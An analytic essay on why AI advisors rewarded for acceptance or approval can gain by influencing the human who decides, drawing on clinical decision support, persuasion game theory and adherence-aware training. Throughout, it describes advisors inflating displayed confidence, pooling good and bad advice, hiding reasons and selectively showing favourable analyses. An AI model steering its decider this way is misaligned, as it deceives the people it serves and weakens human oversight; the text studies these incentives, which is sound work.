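# Incentives for AI advisors to influence the person who decides whether to rely on them

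## Why an AI advisor can have a stake in being believed

An AI advisor recommends, predicts or explains, but a person, the decider, accepts or rejects its advice and makes the final decision. Doctors, loan officers and judges already use software this way. An advisor's builders have to train it, or choose between versions of it, by some measure of success, and several obvious measures depend on the decider accepting the advice. The advisor can then score better by giving better advice, or by presenting advice that is no better than before in a way that makes the decider accept it more often, such as with a higher confidence figure or fewer caveats.

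### A clinic in Nairobi

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool used by Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Each time a clinician typing notes during a visit moves on from an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medication, the software sends the record so far to a language model, which returns a colour, a reason for the colour and an action to consider. Green means no concerns. Yellow rings a bell that the clinician may ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before going on, but the clinician still decides whether to change the plan.

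In every case in this field, the advisor receives information and sends a message, the decider accepts or rejects it, and an outcome follows. The message includes its colour, wording and timing as well as the recommendation. Testing showed Penda's staff how much these details matter. Clinicians may start to ignore red alerts if they see too many. Alerts that arrived after the patient had heard the plan were awkward to act on, so Penda moved them earlier. Changing the timing can determine whether anyone uses a model, even though it doesn't improve the model's grasp of medicine.

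### Acceptance, reliance and how experimenters measure them

Acceptance means following one piece of advice, while reliance is how often the decider follows the advice over many decisions. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that the decider goes with the AI's recommendation, given that it differs from the decider's own, because reliance can't be observed when the two agree. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes trust, a state of mind, from reliance, a behavior that can have causes other than trust, such as a wish to save time.

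Appropriate reliance usually means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Guo and colleagues object that this definition combines two different failures: following advice too often or too seldom, and following it at a sensible rate but in the wrong cases. Combining them has produced odd results. Teams of a person and an AI often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people follow it too little, yet in several experiments most of the loss came from AI mistakes that people had accepted, which the usual definition counts as following it too much. The distinction matters here because a more confident display can easily make people follow advice more often without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

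Experimenters mostly use a set-up called the judge-advisor system. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) traces it to behavioural research of the 1990s on how people take advice from each other. The version in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) is typical. Participants read a profile of a person, make a yes-or-no prediction and state their confidence. They then see the AI's prediction with an explanation and predict again. The difference between the two answers measures the influence of the advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance and found some form of this sequence in 20 of them. Also, 20 of the 22 studies relied on novices, mostly lay users or crowd workers, so the method is better established than its use with professionals.

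On yes-or-no questions, the informative trials are again those where the advice contradicts the participant's first answer. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) showed advice only in those trials, because in a pilot with ten students nobody had changed an answer that the advice confirmed. People tend to move only part of the way toward advice that contradicts them, and *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that they discount it heavily when it is far from their own view. Much advice therefore goes unused, including some that is sound.

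In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran a randomised trial of the Nairobi tool in 2025 and had experts review 1,000 red alerts. The experts rated 918 of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Of the 1,000 alerts, clinicians followed 195 in full, followed 573 in part and disregarded 232. The experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 716 cases. A more persuasive advisor might well have done some good in those clinics, and any account of the incentive to persuade has to allow for that possibility.

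### Three things a builder can reward

An acceptance objective is a training or selection goal that rewards the advisor when the decider follows its advice. An approval objective rewards it for how highly the decider rates its answer. A team objective rewards it for the quality of the final joint decision. Korom and colleagues measured something close to all three of these outcomes.

Penda's managers tracked acceptance through the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last verdict was still red. The rate fell from 35–40% to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts, but stayed at about 40% among colleagues for whom the model ran silently. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and a survey measured approval. Every survey respondent with access to the tool said it improved their care. To assess the joint decisions, 108 physicians rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing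 which clinicians had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group that had it.

Nobody trained the model, GPT-4o, on any of these numbers. It was a general-purpose model working from a written prompt, and the fall in the left-in-red rate owed much to human managers, who coached clinicians and showed them how they ranked against their peers. If somebody had used the left-in-red rate as a reward, the results might have been decent for diagnosis and treatment, where red verdicts did go with worse care. Physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of the visits left in red on diagnosis and in 21% of those left in green. For the choice of tests, the error rates were about the same, at 29% for red and 31% for green, so rewarding the model when clinicians obeyed it would have produced no improvement that the physicians could detect. The rate also depends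 on the model's own verdicts, so a model could lower it by turning green after any edit.

It is also hard to decide what a team objective should count as quality. In the trial by Agweyu and colleagues, clinicians with the tool were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan, but treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% in the control group, with no significant difference after adjustment. The tool would have scored quite differently under a reward based on expert ratings than under one based on recovery.

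Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) formalize the team objective in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* The decider either accepts the recommendation or solves the problem alone. A correct decision adds 1 to the team's utility, a mistake subtracts β, and solving the problem alone subtracts a further λ for time and effort. If the decider would solve it correctly with probability *a*, accepting is at least as good as solving it alone when the advice has a probability of at least *a* − λ/(1 + β) of being right. For a decider who never errs alone (*a* = 1), with β = 1 and λ = 0.5, that threshold is 75%. The classifiers that Bansal and colleagues trained to maximize this utility were often somewhat less accurate overall but gave the team a higher expected utility.

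Their derivation assumes that the decider takes the displayed confidence at face value and that this confidence is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the advice is correct. If the screen instead shows 80% for a recommendation that is right 60% of the time, the decider accepts and can expect a payoff of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, when doing the work would have brought 0.5. An acceptance objective counts this as a success, while a team objective counts it as a loss of 0.3.

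An advisor trained on a team objective can still have an incentive to influence the person who decides. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) estimates, for each kind of case, the probability that a person will accept a recommendation that contradicts them, and trains the advisor on the loss from the final decision. The method treats that probability as a fixed trait of the person, and the advisor adapts to it. If the display can change the probability, changing it becomes another way to reduce the loss.

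### Incentive without intention

The word "incentive" has a narrow meaning in this literature. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) defines an incentive for a behaviour as existing if the behaviour increases the reward that the system receives during training. An advisor therefore has an incentive to influence the decider if some change in what the decider sees would earn it more reward. The advisor need not want to persuade anyone or be aware that there is a person to persuade. The paper treats intent separately and adds that a system does not necessarily act on an incentive it has.

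*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behaviour at a better than chance rate. The learner pursues it if it actually behaves that way. An incentive can therefore be present for a long time with no effect, until someone changes the training.

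They showed this with a deliberately trivial task in which a program had to predict two random numbers. The best honest prediction for both was zero, but inflating the prediction for one number made the other less variable later on, and so easier to predict. Learners trained in the ordinary way did not use this trick. The experimenters then added an outer loop that ran several learners side by side and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Learners now often used the trick, even though the measure of success had not changed. The programs had no intention of influencing anyone, but the outer loop kept whatever scored well.

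A company could do the same to an advisor without noticing. Suppose it tests two versions and keeps the one whose advice users follow more often. If that version won because it left out caveats, the company has rewarded the omission, even though no engineer asked for it.

### Fifty per cent to seventy per cent

An invented example shows where the objectives diverge. An advisor and a decider answer a yes-or-no question, and we count only the cases where they disagree, so exactly one of them is right. The decider accepts the advice in half of these cases, no more often when it is right than when it is wrong. When the advisor shows a higher confidence figure without changing its advice, acceptance rises to 70%.

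Suppose the advisor is right in 80 of every 100 disagreements. At 50% acceptance, the decider adopts 40 correct recommendations and keeps 10 correct answers of their own, so joint accuracy is 50%. When the inflated display raises acceptance to 70%, the decider adopts 56 correct recommendations and keeps 6 correct answers, so accuracy rises to 62%. If the advisor is right in only 40 of the 100, accuracy at 50% acceptance is still 50% (20 correct recommendations adopted, 30 correct answers kept), but the inflated display lowers it to 46% (28 adopted, 18 kept).

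In general, if acceptance is *A* and the advisor is right in a share *q* of disagreements, joint accuracy is *Aq* + (1 − *A*)(1 − *q*). Each extra point of acceptance changes accuracy by 2*q* − 1 points, so accuracy rises if *q* is above one half and falls if it is below. The acceptance objective doesn't depend on *q*, so the inflated display scores 20 points higher on it in both cases. On the team objective, that display scores higher only where the advisor is the better judge. An approval objective could favor either display, depending on whether people like a confident answer and whether they give their rating before they learn the outcome.

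Even in the favourable case, helping the decider tell good advice from bad can improve accuracy more than inflation does. Suppose the advisor is right in 80 disagreements out of 100, as before, and the decider accepts 60% of its correct recommendations and 10% of its wrong ones. Overall acceptance is still 50%, but joint accuracy is 66%, higher than with the inflated display. An acceptance objective would not reward this help, because overall acceptance is unchanged.

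### The human decision as a safeguard

Lawmakers often treat a final human decision as protection against a faulty machine. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's text, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on such output automatically. These duties apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains when such software is not regulated as a medical device. One of the four conditions is that a health professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so need not rely primarily on it, according to the transcript that the consultancy Innolitics published as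 *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

Leaving the decision to a person is sensible, since the person may know things that the software does not, and someone has to answer for the result. The person's decision also serves as a check on the advisor's conduct, but only if their judgement does not simply follow the advisor's message, which can influence it strongly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The experimenters had written the suggestions themselves and made the first ten correct to establish credibility, so these results did not involve a system that had learned,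 over thousands of cases, which presentation wins a radiologist's agreement.

Whether a system would learn that, and what would follow, are mostly empirical questions. A decider who knows what the advisor gains from a yes might discount its messages and come to no harm, which formal models of persuasion can test. An invented example cannot show whether changing the display, but not the advice, moves real people by twenty points or by two. The existence of an incentive also does not show that models trained on acceptance or approval find and use it, or that companies train on such signals. The case in which accuracy rises to 62% is harder to judge, because the decision improved but the decider saw a false number. It is unclear whether that is assistance or manipulation, and whether the answer changes when the decider is also the overseer. If the incentive proves strong, it is also an open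 question whether a different reward can remove it or the decider needs protection from outside.

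## Theory: steering a decider who reasons perfectly

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied how well people can protect themselves by discounting advice from someone who gains if they say yes, mostly with lobbyists, salespeople and other human experts in mind. In their models, the advisor (the "sender") has information that the decider (the "receiver") needs, and the decider uses Bayes' rule to update probabilities on new evidence. The models leave out haste, gullibility and automation bias, so any influence the advisor still has in them does not depend on a human failing.

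The results depend heavily on whether the advisor commits in advance to a rule for what it reveals. In cheap talk, an informed sender makes no such commitment and can send any message without penalty. In Bayesian persuasion, the sender does commit, and a rational receiver knows the rule.

### Cheap talk

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model. Suppose an advisor knows the best dose of a drug, a number θ that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A doctor who does not know θ chooses a dose *a* and suffers a loss of (*a* − θ)². The advisor's loss is (*a* − θ − *b*)², so it does best when the dose exceeds θ by *b*, the bias. Let *b* be 0.05.

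If the doctor believed every figure, the advisor would do best to add 0.05 to the truth. A doctor who expected this would subtract 0.05, so the advisor would then do best to add 0.10, and so on, until exact figures carried no information. Vague messages can still carry some. Sobel and Crawford proved that in every equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side can gain by changing alone) the sender divides the range of possible values into intervals and in effect reveals only which interval contains the truth.

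A doctor who learns only the interval chooses its midpoint. When the truth lies exactly on the boundary between two intervals, the advisor must do equally well with either message, so its preferred dose must be halfway between the two midpoints. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, reduces this condition to θₙ₊₁ = 2θₙ − θₙ₋₁ + 4*b*, where the θₙ are the cut-offs, so each interval is longer than the one below it by 4*b*, which is 0.2 here. Three intervals fill the range if their lengths are 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53, with cut-offs near 0.13 and 0.47. A fourth does not fit, because the upper three alone would take up more than 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2, and the range is only 1 long. The advisor therefore has at most three informative messages, and the doctor responds with a dose of 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73.

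With a larger bias, the intervals grow faster, so fewer of them fit and the top one covers more of the range:

| Bias | Most intervals possible | Cut-offs | Doctor's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.031 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

In the last row the doctor learns nothing. The advisor also does worse when the doctor learns less, because its expected loss is the doctor's plus *b*². At a bias of 0.05, the advisor's loss is about 0.018. It would be 0.0025 if the advisor could only tell the truth and the doctor knew this. Both sides would gain from a device that forced the advisor to be honest.

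These figures describe the most informative equilibrium. There is always another equilibrium in which the messages mean nothing and the doctor ignores them. According to *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), human senders in laboratory versions of the game often reveal more than even the most informative equilibrium predicts.

An advisor rewarded for acceptance can convey less than one with a small bias, because its reward for a yes is the same whatever the truth. Wolitzky notes that an advisor who always prefers a yes to a no conveys nothing in any equilibrium. If one message won more acceptances than another, the advisor would always send it, and the decider would learn nothing from it.

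An advisor can credibly convey some information when the decider has more than one option to accept. In an example that Wolitzky takes from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller has two goods, and the buyer will take at most one. The seller earns the same from either, so it has no reason to lie about which is better. An honest comparison raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and both sides gain. But even a slight difference in what the seller earned from each good would probably determine what it told the buyer. Having rival advisors can also give the decider more information, since the decider can compare their reports.

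### Bayesian persuasion

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who designs an investigation to win convictions from a rational judge. Researchers have since used this game to train language models. The same numbers can describe an advisor and a decider at a clinic. Suppose referring a patient to a specialist is right in 30% of the clinic's cases. The decider considers a wrong referral and a missed one equally bad, and so refers the patient whenever the probability that a referral is right is at least 50%. The advisor earns 1 for each referral and 0 otherwise.

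Without advice, the decider never refers anyone and is correct in 70% of cases. If the advisor discloses everything it knows, the decider refers the right 30% and is always correct. The advisor's best rule is to recommend a referral whenever one is right and in 3/7 of the cases where one is wrong. Out of 100 cases, it then recommends 30 correct referrals and 30 mistaken ones. Recommendations are right exactly half the time, so the decider accepts them all, which doubles the referral rate from 30% under full disclosure to 60%. In the other 40 cases, the decider knows a referral would be wrong. The decider is therefore correct in 30 + 40 = 70 cases, the same as without advice.

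The decider knows all this, including that the rule exists to win acceptances, and still can't do better than to accept. The result does not depend on the tie at 50%, which Kamenica and Gentzkow resolve in the advisor's favour. If the advisor recommended 42% of the wrong referrals instead of 3/7 (42.9%), its recommendations would be right slightly more than half the time and the acceptance rate would be 59.4%.

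Calibrated confidence does not prevent this either. The screen could show "50% likely to be right" beside each of the 60 recommendations and "0%" in the other 40 cases, and both figures would be accurate. The harm comes from the advisor giving the same message for the 30 good referrals and the 30 bad ones, even though it can tell them apart.

### The general method

Kamenica and Gentzkow solve all such problems in the same way. Let μ be the decider's belief, here the probability that the referral is right, and let μ₀ be the belief before any message. Let *v*(μ) be the advisor's expected payoff when the decider acts on belief μ. A disclosure rule spreads the decider's belief over several values, with probabilities τ(μ). Bayes' rule imposes only one restriction on that spread, which is that the beliefs must average out to the starting point:

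Σ τ(μ) μ = μ₀.

Every spread that meets this condition can come from some disclosure rule, so the advisor has to find the spread with the highest average payoff, Σ τ(μ) *v*(μ). On a graph of *v*, a string stretched tightly over the top of the curve traces the concave envelope *V*, the smallest concave function that is nowhere below *v*. The highest average payoff the advisor can get is *V*(μ₀), and persuasion benefits the advisor exactly when *V*(μ₀) > *v*(μ₀).

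In the referral example, *v* is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 for beliefs of 0.5 or higher. The string runs straight from 0 at μ = 0 to 1 at μ = 0.5, so *V*(μ) = 2μ on that stretch and *V*(0.3) = 0.6. The best rule produces the beliefs at the two ends of that stretch, 0 and 0.5.

If the decider accepts only when their belief is at least *t*, and μ₀ is below *t*, the highest possible acceptance rate is μ₀/*t*. Raising *t* from 50% to 75% cuts acceptance to 40 in 100 cases. Only 10 of those 40 referrals are mistaken, and the decider is correct in 90% of all cases. A clinic could therefore get better information by holding to a stricter standard than the consequences of its errors justify. It would have to keep to that standard even when a recommendation had a 60% chance of being right and accepting it would be the better choice at the time.

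An advisor does best by disclosing nothing if *v* is concave and everything if *v* is convex. An advisor rewarded with the decider's own payoff has a convex *v*, so a team objective leads to full disclosure in this model. However, advisors with shared goals can still hide information when communication is limited.

The same graph shows how much a sender gains from commitment. Wolitzky presents a result of Lipnowski and Ravid for senders whose payoff depends only on the receiver's action. Without commitment, the best such a sender can achieve is the quasi-concave envelope of *v*, the lowest curve on or above *v* that never falls and then rises again. In the referral example, *v* already has this shape, so the envelope is *v* itself, which is zero at 0.3. The 60% acceptance rate therefore depends entirely on the advisor's commitment to its rule.

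### Whether a trained model is committed to a rule

A deployed AI model resembles a sender with commitment. Its developer fixes the weights, and the same policy then answers thousands of users. The model can't switch to a more advantageous message in a particular case unless the policy already provides for that. But *Information Bargaining* (2025) divides commitment into three steps: the sender chooses a rule, tells it to the receiver, and follows it. A frozen model has a rule and follows it, but nobody has told the users what it is. They see only its messages and, at best, a general accuracy figure.

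The developer may not know the rule either, because training produced it. *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment* (2026) treats the designer's uncertainty, opacity to the receiver and weak enforcement of an announced policy as separate departures from the standard theory. All three can apply to an AI advisor. Even a published rule may stop applying when the provider updates the model.

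Users might work out the rule from experience. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) studies receivers who must do this over repeated rounds, and finds that rules designed for receivers who already know them serve the sender less well in that setting. Learning is slow when differences in accuracy are small. A clinician would need about 400 recommendations with known outcomes to tell 50% accuracy from 45%, and many outcomes are never reported to the clinic.

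*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) gives conditions under which a sender can get the full persuasion payoff without commitment, by disclosing selectively. The sender runs the same test several times, discloses the most favourable result, and stays silent if none is favourable enough. The receiver does not know how many tests the sender ran, but correctly accounts for the selection. An AI system that generated several analyses of a case and displayed the most convincing one would be doing something similar.

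Neither theory fits well while training continues. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) put a reinforcement-learning advisor, which adjusts its messages according to the payoffs they bring, into Crawford and Sobel's game with a decider who always responds optimally. With shared preferences, informative communication emerged even when the initial messages were meaningless. With conflicting preferences, behaviour kept cycling. The cycles conveyed a good deal of information and gave higher payoffs than any static equilibrium, so the cheap-talk results may be too pessimistic about systems that keep learning.

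Bayesian persuasion is still useful where commitment is doubtful, because Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender gains at least as much in their model as in any other communication game with the same preferences and starting beliefs. So 60% is the highest acceptance rate the referral advisor can achieve if the decider is rational and understands how the advisor behaves. If acceptance in such a clinic reached 80%, then the deciders misjudged the advisor's rule or reasoned badly, or the analyst misjudged the deciders' standards.

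### What a rational decider is guaranteed

If a rational decider knows the rule, advice can't make them worse off on average than having none, because they could ignore it. The decider's best expected payoff at belief μ is *U*(μ) = maxₐ Σ μ(ω)*u*(*a*, ω), where ω stands for the possible states of the world and *u* for the payoff from action *a*. *U* is convex because it is the maximum of several linear functions of μ. Its average over the beliefs that advice can produce is therefore at least its value at the prior belief μ₀: Σ τ(μ)*U*(μ) ≥ *U*(μ₀), where τ(μ) is the probability that advice leads to belief μ.

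By the same reasoning, the inflated display that raised acceptance from 50% to 70% in the earlier example would not work on a decider who reasons perfectly. If the decider knows that the screen now shows 80% where it used to show 60%, they will read 80% as 60% and act as before. To influence such a decider, the advisor has to change which cases share a message rather than just relabel the messages.

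This guarantee is still weak. It only compares advice with no advice, so the referral advisor satisfies it while leaving the decider correct 30 percentage points less often than full disclosure would. It also holds only on average. In 30 of the 100 cases, the decider accepts a wrong referral that they would have rejected without advice.

The guarantee fails most easily when the decider doesn't know the advisor's rule. Suppose that during a trial the advisor recommended all 30 correct referrals and only 10 mistaken ones, so 75% of its recommendations were right. After an update, it recommends referral in every case. A decider who still relies on the trial results accepts all 100 recommendations and is correct in 30 cases, down from 70 without advice. True statements can mislead in the same way if the decider overlooks how the advisor selected them. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI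 Decision-Making* (2026) distinguishes a sophisticated receiver, who accounts for how an algorithm picks the facts it highlights, from a naive one, who treats those facts as if nobody had picked them.

The guarantee also assumes that the decider cares only about the quality of the decision and that gathering further information costs nothing. Two recent models of AI advice drop these assumptions.

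### Hidden reasons and professional reputation

*Attribution and Persuasion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) models a doctor who has made an initial decision and an AI that disagrees with it. Each case has two features. The critical feature gives the right answer and the other is noise, but neither the doctor nor the AI knows for certain which is which. The doctor or the AI may overlook a feature that is present, but neither ever sees one that is absent.

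Suppose the doctor has decided against treatment and the AI recommends it. In an attention difference, the AI has detected something the doctor missed in the feature the doctor considers critical. In a comprehension difference, neither has found anything in that feature, and the AI recommends treatment because it considers the other feature critical. If the AI shows its reasons, the doctor can see the oversight in an attention difference and always accepts the recommendation. In a comprehension difference, the doctor accepts it only if unsure enough of their own judgement. Li and colleagues think this may explain why radiologists in one field study relied on AI more for lung cancer, where the main difficulty is spotting a nodule, than for breast imaging, where the main difficulty is interpreting what everyone can see.

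If the AI shows only its recommendation, the doctor has to estimate which kind of disagreement this is, and the possibility of an oversight makes the recommendation more persuasive. We can calculate the effect from the parameter values behind one of the paper's graphs, where the AI identifies the critical feature 77.5% of the time. If the AI shows its reasons, a comprehension difference persuades doctors who identify the feature up to about 79% of the time. If it hides them, that limit rises to about 85%. A doctor who identifies the feature 82% of the time is a better judge than the AI and would reject its argument if they could see it, but would accept the bare recommendation. As in the referral example, the advisor gains by sending the same message in strong and weak cases.

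Hiding the AI's reasons usually makes decisions worse, because the doctor has less to go on. Li and colleagues find an exception when doctors care about their reputation. Suppose some doctors have perfect judgement, others have worse judgement than the AI, and an evaluator can see whether they change their minds. When the reasons are shown, the best doctors rightly keep their own view if they and the AI disagree because they understand the case differently. The weaker doctors also keep theirs, because changing their minds would expose them, and so they reject advice they should take. When the reasons are hidden, even the best doctors change their minds, so doing so no longer damages anyone's reputation. If weaker doctors are common enough, overall accuracy rises.

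This exception is narrow. If the AI and the doctor tended to see things that weren't there, rather than miss things that were, hiding the reasons would make the AI less persuasive. Audits that made the best doctors' decisions hard to imitate could also remove the benefit of hiding them. Letting doctors consult the AI in private also addresses reputational worries, without hiding anything from them. An acceptance objective can favour hidden reasons whether or not reputations are at stake, while a team objective favours them only where hiding corrects some other distortion.

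### Advice that stops people from checking

Deciders often look for more information after hearing advice. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, September 2026) models a rational decider who hears the advice, chooses how much to investigate at a cost, and then acts. The paper measures decision quality by the payoff from the final action, without subtracting the cost of investigating, since the decider often bears that cost privately.

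The main example involves a treatment and three kinds of patient. Out of every 1,000, 300 have a mild condition and would gain 1 unit each from treatment, 600 have a condition that makes treatment harmful and would lose 3 units each, and 100 are severely ill and would gain 3 units each. Without AI, the decider investigates before choosing. At the best level of effort, the decider treats about 133 of the mild patients, 9 of those whom treatment harms and 86 of the severely ill, for a total benefit of 364 units. The effort of investigating is equivalent to a loss of 244 units for the decider.

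Now an AI identifies the severely ill without error. The decider treats all 100 of them, for a benefit of 300 units. Of the remaining patients, one third are mild cases and two thirds would be harmed by treatment. Sorting them is no longer worth the effort, so the decider stops investigating and treats none of them. The benefit to patients falls by 17.6%, although the AI was never wrong and the decider responded rationally. The decider's net payoff rises from 120 units to 300 because the decider no longer spends effort on investigating. If the decider is a doctor and the benefit goes to the patients, a guarantee about the doctor's own payoff does not protect the patients.

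Chen and colleagues prove that this loss is impossible when there are only two possible states of the world, for any set of actions and payoffs and a broad class of information costs. The loss therefore can't occur in simple yes-or-no models, including the referral example. With three or more states, improving the advice can lower decision quality before raising it. In another of their examples, decision quality is 5.36 without AI, 4.42 with a coarse signal and 5.72 when the AI reveals everything.

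In the treatment example, the cost of investigating is proportional to the expected fall in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. With costs of this kind, advice never lowers the decider's net payoff. Chen and colleagues construct a case with a different cost formula, based on squared probabilities, in which advice lowers decision quality by about 22% and the decider's net payoff by about 21%. This is a true exception to the guarantee, because the decider is rational and knows exactly how the signal works. The advice changes the decider's starting beliefs, and under this formula the investigation the decider would have made without advice now costs more on average, so disregarding the message no longer restores the original position.

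Chen and colleagues take the advice as given, so nobody in their model is trying to influence the decider. An advisor trained to get its advice accepted could have a reason to produce this kind of advice, because a decider who stops checking will find fewer reasons to reject it.

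## Theory: when an advisor shares the decider's goals and still hides information

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, an advisor that receives the decider's payoff discloses everything. This result assumes that the advisor can pass on everything it knows and that the decider makes the best use of it. In practice, advice is short, and people ignore or misread some of it. An advisor that shares the decider's goals can then improve decisions by recommending its second choice, staying silent, or hiding something the decider would otherwise have seen.

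### Recommending the second-best plan

Suppose plan A is worth 10 if the decider follows both of its steps, and nothing otherwise. Plan B is worth 6 as long as the decider follows its first step. If the decider follows each step independently with probability *p*, recommending A has an expected value of 10*p*² and recommending B has an expected value of 6*p*. B is therefore the better recommendation whenever *p* is below 0.6, even though A is worth more when followed fully. For example, at *p* = 0.5, the expected value is 2.5 for A and 3 for B.

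An advisor that recommends B to such a decider is acting in the decider's interest. But the decider never learns of a plan worth 10, which might have been reason enough to follow both steps.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, study this problem for long sequences of decisions. Their decider follows the advice with a fixed probability and otherwise follows existing practice, which can do harm in situations that arise only from following the new advice. In one of their examples, which could describe a doctor and an unfamiliar treatment, existing practice has a value of 0.50 and the new plan has a value of 0.55 if the doctor follows it throughout. If the doctor follows it half the time, their formula gives about 0.28, because the doctor often starts the new treatment and then returns to existing practice for the next step. The new plan beats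 existing practice only if the doctor follows more than 95% of the advice. They prove that for any level of adherence below 100%, there are cases in which recommending the best plan does worse than existing practice by an arbitrarily large margin.

The losses in the more realistic simulations are smaller and depend heavily on the decider's habits. When a machine operator habitually repairs nothing, recommending the ideal repair schedule can lose up to 13% of the achievable return. In a simplified drug-dosing problem, the worst loss is 6.5% for a doctor who habitually gives a low dose, 1% for a medium dose and almost nothing for a high dose.

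The best plan is also the best advice when each decision stands alone, as when patients arrive independently and treating one doesn't affect the next. Partial adherence then lowers the payoff but doesn't change what the advisor should say. The best plan and the best advice also coincide once adherence is high enough. In the dosing problem, that threshold is 82%, 51% or 20%, depending on the doctor's habit.

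Companies already adjust advice in this way. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a study by Sun and colleagues in Alibaba's warehouses, where an algorithm tells packers which box to use. Sun and colleagues changed the recommendation for orders where packers were more likely than not to overrule it. Packers then overruled the algorithm 19.3% less often, and packing time fell by 4.5%.

Besides leaving out the better plan, an advisor can adjust its advice by recommending a figure it doesn't consider right. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) covers settings such as driver assistance, where the recommendation is a number. The paper's cost function depends on what the person does, not on what the system recommended. If drivers typically brake four-fifths as hard as the display suggests, an advisor that wants a braking force of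 4 should therefore display 5.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also prove that if the advisor always adapts its advice, the best achievable result never gets worse as adherence rises. This gives an advisor with a team objective another reason to raise adherence if it can.

### Advising only when the person is likely to listen

Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, build the decider's likely response into the advisor's training. They call their method REV-AI, for "reliable and value-maximizing". It applies where an expert first makes a judgement alone and the advisor can then contradict it. The expert begins with practice cases, from which the method estimates how likely this person is to accept contradictory advice. The estimate, *p*, depends on how confident the expert is and on how much confidence the advisor displays. The advisor then learns to minimise

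*L* = *p* · *V*(*y*, *ŷ*) + (1 − *p*) · *V*(*y*, *h*) + *α* · 1[*ŷ* ≠ *h*].

Here *y* is the correct answer, *ŷ* is the advice, *h* is the expert's own answer, and *V* is the loss from a wrong final decision. The last term penalizes each contradiction between *ŷ* and *h* by *α*, because experts spend time resolving it. Withholding advice counts as setting *ŷ* equal to *h*.

Suppose the question is yes-or-no and every mistake adds 1 to the loss. If the advice is right with probability *q* and the expert listens with probability *p*, contradicting the expert lowers the expected loss by *p*(2*q* − 1) − *α*, so the advisor should speak when this is positive. The first term is the gain from extra acceptance in the earlier example of the inflated display, and *α* is the loss from interrupting. With *α* = 0.1, an advisor that is 80% sure should speak if the expert has more than a one-in-six chance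 of listening. If it is 60% sure, that chance has to exceed one half. The advisor therefore keeps quiet about some mistakes it has probably detected, because it expects the expert to dismiss the warning.

Wolczynski and colleagues tested the method with simulated experts on data about heart disease, loan applications and staff departures. It added value or at least did not make matters worse. A conventional advisor, which was trained for its own accuracy and always gave advice, produced the largest losses, sometimes even when it was more accurate than the expert. In one heart disease setting, the expert was right 83% of the time and the conventional model 78%. That model made the final decisions worse even when contradicting the expert carried no penalty, while a REV-AI advisor of the same type could improve them.

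One simulated doctor diagnosed 90% of men and 60% of women correctly, and was 97.5% confident in every diagnosis. Most patients were men, but 65% of the diagnoses that the REV-AI advisor contradicted were of women. The rules it learned for women were more accurate and more confident, and the doctor was nearly twice as likely to accept them as the conventional advisor's. Another version, which ignored the doctor's reluctance to accept advice, was also highly accurate about women, but it persuaded the doctor less often and so corrected fewer mistakes.

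A second case shows that an advisor can pursue a team objective and still display misleading information. Missing a case of heart disease counted as three times as bad as a false alarm. The REV-AI advisor prevented 70% of the missed diagnoses, compared with 26% for the conventional one. When it contradicted the doctor, it displayed an average confidence of 86.5% but was right only 35.1% of the time. The displayed figure was a rule's accuracy over all the training cases that rule covered, including the many on which the doctor and the rule would have agreed. The doctor made 17.6% more mistakes in total, but they were less serious on average.

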